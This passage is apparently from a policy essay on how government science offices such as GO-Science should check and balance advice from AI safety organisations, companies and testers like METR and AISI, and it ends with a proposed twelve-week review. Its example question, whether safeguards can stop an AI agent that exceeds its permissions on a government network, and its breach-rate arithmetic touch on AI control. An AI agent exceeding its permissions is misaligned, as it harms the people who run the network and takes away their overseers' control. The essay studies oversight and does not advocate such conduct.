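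If GO-Science had asked METR to check the passages that used its work, METR might have noticed that the seven-month doubling time was out of date. An office can also find such errors by recalculating every important rate from the figures it cites and putting a date beside each one.

The next check is whether the measurement is relevant to the office's question. A 50 per cent success rate may be an impressive sign of progress but useless for running a public service. Suppose a department needs an AI system to complete three tasks in a row, and it has an even chance of success on each. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete all three only one time in eight. The department would need to know the length of task the system can complete with 95 or 99 per cent reliability, which may be far shorter than the length it can complete half the time.

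An office should also look for measurements from other organisations. GO-Science cited the research organisation Epoch AI for early evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks. AISI's cyberattack tests offer another comparison, although they too cover work that computers can often check. Even if METR and AISI agree that progress is fast in software, their results don't show what AI can do in a benefits office.

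A department could run a small test of its own. Staff could choose 20 ordinary tasks, time experienced colleagues doing them, and give the same tasks to an AI system. People who don't know which answers came from AI would then mark the results. The test would be cheap but imprecise. If the system succeeded at 10 of the 20 tasks, its true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The department would need more tasks before relying on the result, but even a small test could reveal that a system good at programming can't handle the department's forms.

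The office should tell readers who funds the organisation that supplied the figures, and whether AI companies gave it early access to their models and on what terms. METR chooses what to measure, and that choice affects what officials notice. For example, measuring how long a task AI systems can complete does not show how often they ignore instructions.

### Lending staff and sharing research

An organisation can influence an office more by lending it a person than by sending it a document. A person on secondment works temporarily for the office, usually while still employed by the organisation. A fellowship can work similarly, with a university, charity or company paying for a specialist to spend a year or two in government. Someone who is present when officials choose a question or write the first draft can affect a report more than a reviewer who sees it near the end.

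GO-Science had Luke Cargan of AISI on its team for the 2026 scenarios. This gave the science office regular help from a body that tests AI models. Both were part of the government, so ministers remained responsible for them.

The arrangement is more delicate when an outside body pays. Suppose a charity that considers AI an extreme danger pays a computer scientist's salary at a science office that has no AI specialist. The office gains knowledge it badly needs, and the scientist may be quite sceptical of the charity's view. But the scientist may also hope to work for the charity again, and the office may start to study the charity's favourite subject because somebody is available to do it. A company's employee working at the office would pose a similar problem, and might also learn about plans to regulate the company.

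An office can reduce these risks by choosing fellows itself, naming their funder in every report they work on, and keeping them away from decisions about that funder. It could also ask several funders to pay into a common pool, so that no fellow depends on a single funder. Funders' influence over the choice of subject is the hardest to control. If donors will pay for specialists in loss of control but not in welfare fraud, the office should use some of its own money to fill the gap.

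Grants can also make these organisations dependent on the government. In 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued that companies underfund some safety research because it lies outside their commercial interests. It asked the government to pay for research programmes proposed by MIRI and others, including one it had helped develop. This is a good case for public funding, but an organisation that receives it may become reluctant to criticise the government. If a separate research funder awards the grants, the organisation can disagree with the science office without risking its income.

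Ten years later, DARPA's AI Forge programme is funding research on interpretability and control, subjects close to several of the 2016 requests. AI companies and military officials helped choose the programme's problems, so this similarity does not show that the earlier submissions led to the funding.

Partners in joint research also have to agree on who can publish what. AISI's rules, for example, kept most of the conversations from the 2026 persuasion experiments private. A partner such as Concordia AI, which helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, has more influence if it can also publish its own view of the test results.

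### Are safety organisations too influential?

The first argument against relying on safety organisations is that their funding can skew which experts are available. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe can pay many people to study it full time, but few people have a similar reason to fund full-time research into why a catastrophe is unlikely. An office that invites whichever experts are available may then hear from people who mostly agree, and mistake the donors' priorities for the balance of scientific opinion.

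Opposition in 2016 came from people with broader interests, who were unlikely to follow every later consultation on extreme risk as closely as MIRI would. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told OSTP that officials should avoid alarming language while the danger of a runaway AI was entirely speculative. Sven Koenig, writing for a group of AI researchers in the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, argued that exaggerated optimism and pessimism about AI were both harmful.

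Safety organisations can reply that they sell no AI products and that somebody has to study dangers that companies might prefer to ignore. MIRI also advised against broad regulation in 2016, which is evidence against the idea that these organisations exaggerate the danger to obtain strict rules. But if the government accepts that extreme risks deserve research, organisations that do it can still expect more grants, staff and attention.

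AI companies have larger financial interests. GO-Science pointed out in 2023 that many experts who predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. Companies need to attract investors and users, and GO-Science thought these incentives were "highly likely to influence" what their staff said in public and in private. Independent experts generally could not examine how the models worked, so the people with the best access to the evidence also had some of the strongest reasons to present it in a particular way.

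When a source has an interest in a claim, an office has reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it. The 2023 UK government paper reported that several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of human-level AI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts thought it would never arrive. By 2026 GO-Science itself expected systems to approach human performance in some important fields within a few years. The companies' staff had reason to promote their products, but their forecasts now look more plausible than those of the experts who ruled out human-level AI.

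The same three questions help in judging both companies and safety organisations: who pays for the work, who chooses the research question, and who can publish the results. The table applies them to cases involving outside researchers.

| Case | Who paid | Who chose the question | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's submission, 2016 | MIRI, since OSTP did not pay for replies | OSTP | OSTP and MIRI, and both did |
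| Expert advice to GO-Science, 2023 and 2026 | Not stated | GO-Science | GO-Science published the reports but not individual comments |
| METR's task-length figures | METR and its funders | METR | METR |
| Persuasion experiments, 2026 | AISI | The research team, including AISI staff | The research team, within AISI's rules on transcripts |

Google answered the 2016 consultation on the same terms as MIRI. Both recommended research in which their own staff were involved, and OSTP published both replies. Companies have an advantage mainly because they can withhold information that a government needs, such as the results of internal tests, whereas safety organisations usually have few such secrets. Companies can also gain formal power over the advice, as they have on PCAST, where their leaders help decide the conclusions of a study that could affect their businesses. None of the safety organisations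 in the table had such power.

The three questions do not cover everything. An office can choose its own question but word it in a way that suits the only specialists it knows. It can also be free to publish its report but invite only reviewers who share the same view. That risk is greatest where the evidence is weak, because the reviewers' general outlook then affects the answer more. The best protection is to include, early enough to affect the work, an informed person who disagrees.

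### A proposal for a twelve-week review

The author proposes that a science office work with two organisations that disagree and publish the result on a date announced at the start. For example, the office could ask whether existing safeguards can stop an AI agent that exceeds its permissions on a government computer network.

The two organisations could resemble MIRI and AAAI in 2016. One, a long-term safety organisation, might argue that capable agents need new methods of control, while the other, an engineering society, might argue that established safety engineering is enough. Both would need specialists who understand current AI agents, because a poorly informed opponent would make the other side's case look stronger than it is.

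| Week | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the question, the participants and their interests, and the publication date | The office |
| 2–3 | Write separate answers of up to 2,000 words | Each organisation |
| 4–6 | Check the evidence, recalculate important figures and ask AI companies for test results and incident records | The office |
| 7 | Meet to find out why the answers differ | Both organisations, with the office in the chair |
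| 8 | Write a draft with the office's own conclusion | The office |
| 9–10 | Review the draft | Three outside reviewers |
| 11 | Correct the draft, write any dissents and remove dangerous details | The office and both organisations |
| 12 | Publish the report, reviews and dissents | The office |

The office would pay both organisations the same fixed fee from its own budget. Each organisation would name every funder that supplied more than 5 per cent of its income in the past three years. The people doing the work would also declare recent jobs, grants and investments connected with AI. These declarations would be published in the first week, while there was still time to replace anyone who had a serious conflict of interest.

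The two organisations would write their answers separately, so that the more confident one did not determine how the other framed its answer. Each answer would include an estimate of the risk, the best evidence against the organisation's view, and a finding that would change its mind. Anyone else could send evidence during the same two weeks, so that the review did not depend entirely on what the two organisations knew.

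The meeting in week 7 might show that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose the safety organisation puts the chance of at least one serious breach in a year at 30 per cent, and the engineers put it at 3 per cent. The office asks how many tasks each expects the agents to do unsupervised. The safety organisation has assumed 1,000 and the engineers 100. If each task carries the same independent risk, their estimates imply roughly one breach in 2,800 tasks and one in 3,300. They almost agree about how safe the agents are and differ mainly about how much the government will use them. A minister could respond by limiting the number of unsupervised tasks.

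If the disagreement remained, the office would have to say which answer it found more convincing and why. Printing both without a judgement would make a weak argument look as good as a strong one. The organisations could correct factual errors but could not veto the office's conclusion. Each could add a dissent of up to 1,000 words. The office could cut only information that would help an attacker, and it would mark any cuts.

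The three reviewers could be a statistician, a computer security specialist and someone who runs government networks. None would have taken money from either organisation or from an AI developer in the past three years. The office would publish their comments with its replies, so readers could see what changed and who had asked for it. Readers cannot see this in GO-Science's acknowledgements or the 2016 consultation.

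Ministers would receive the report two days before publication but could not change or delay it. A fixed date would make a delay obvious, though it would not force a determined government to publish. The American testing centre stopped publishing its safety reports without a clear explanation, and outsiders had no timetable to hold it to. If some evidence arrived late, the office would publish on time, list what was missing and add an update later.

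Twelve weeks would be enough to examine existing evidence but not to run a large experiment. AI companies might also refuse to share their records. The office could not compel them, but it could name the companies it had asked, describe what it had requested and explain how the missing records might change its answer.
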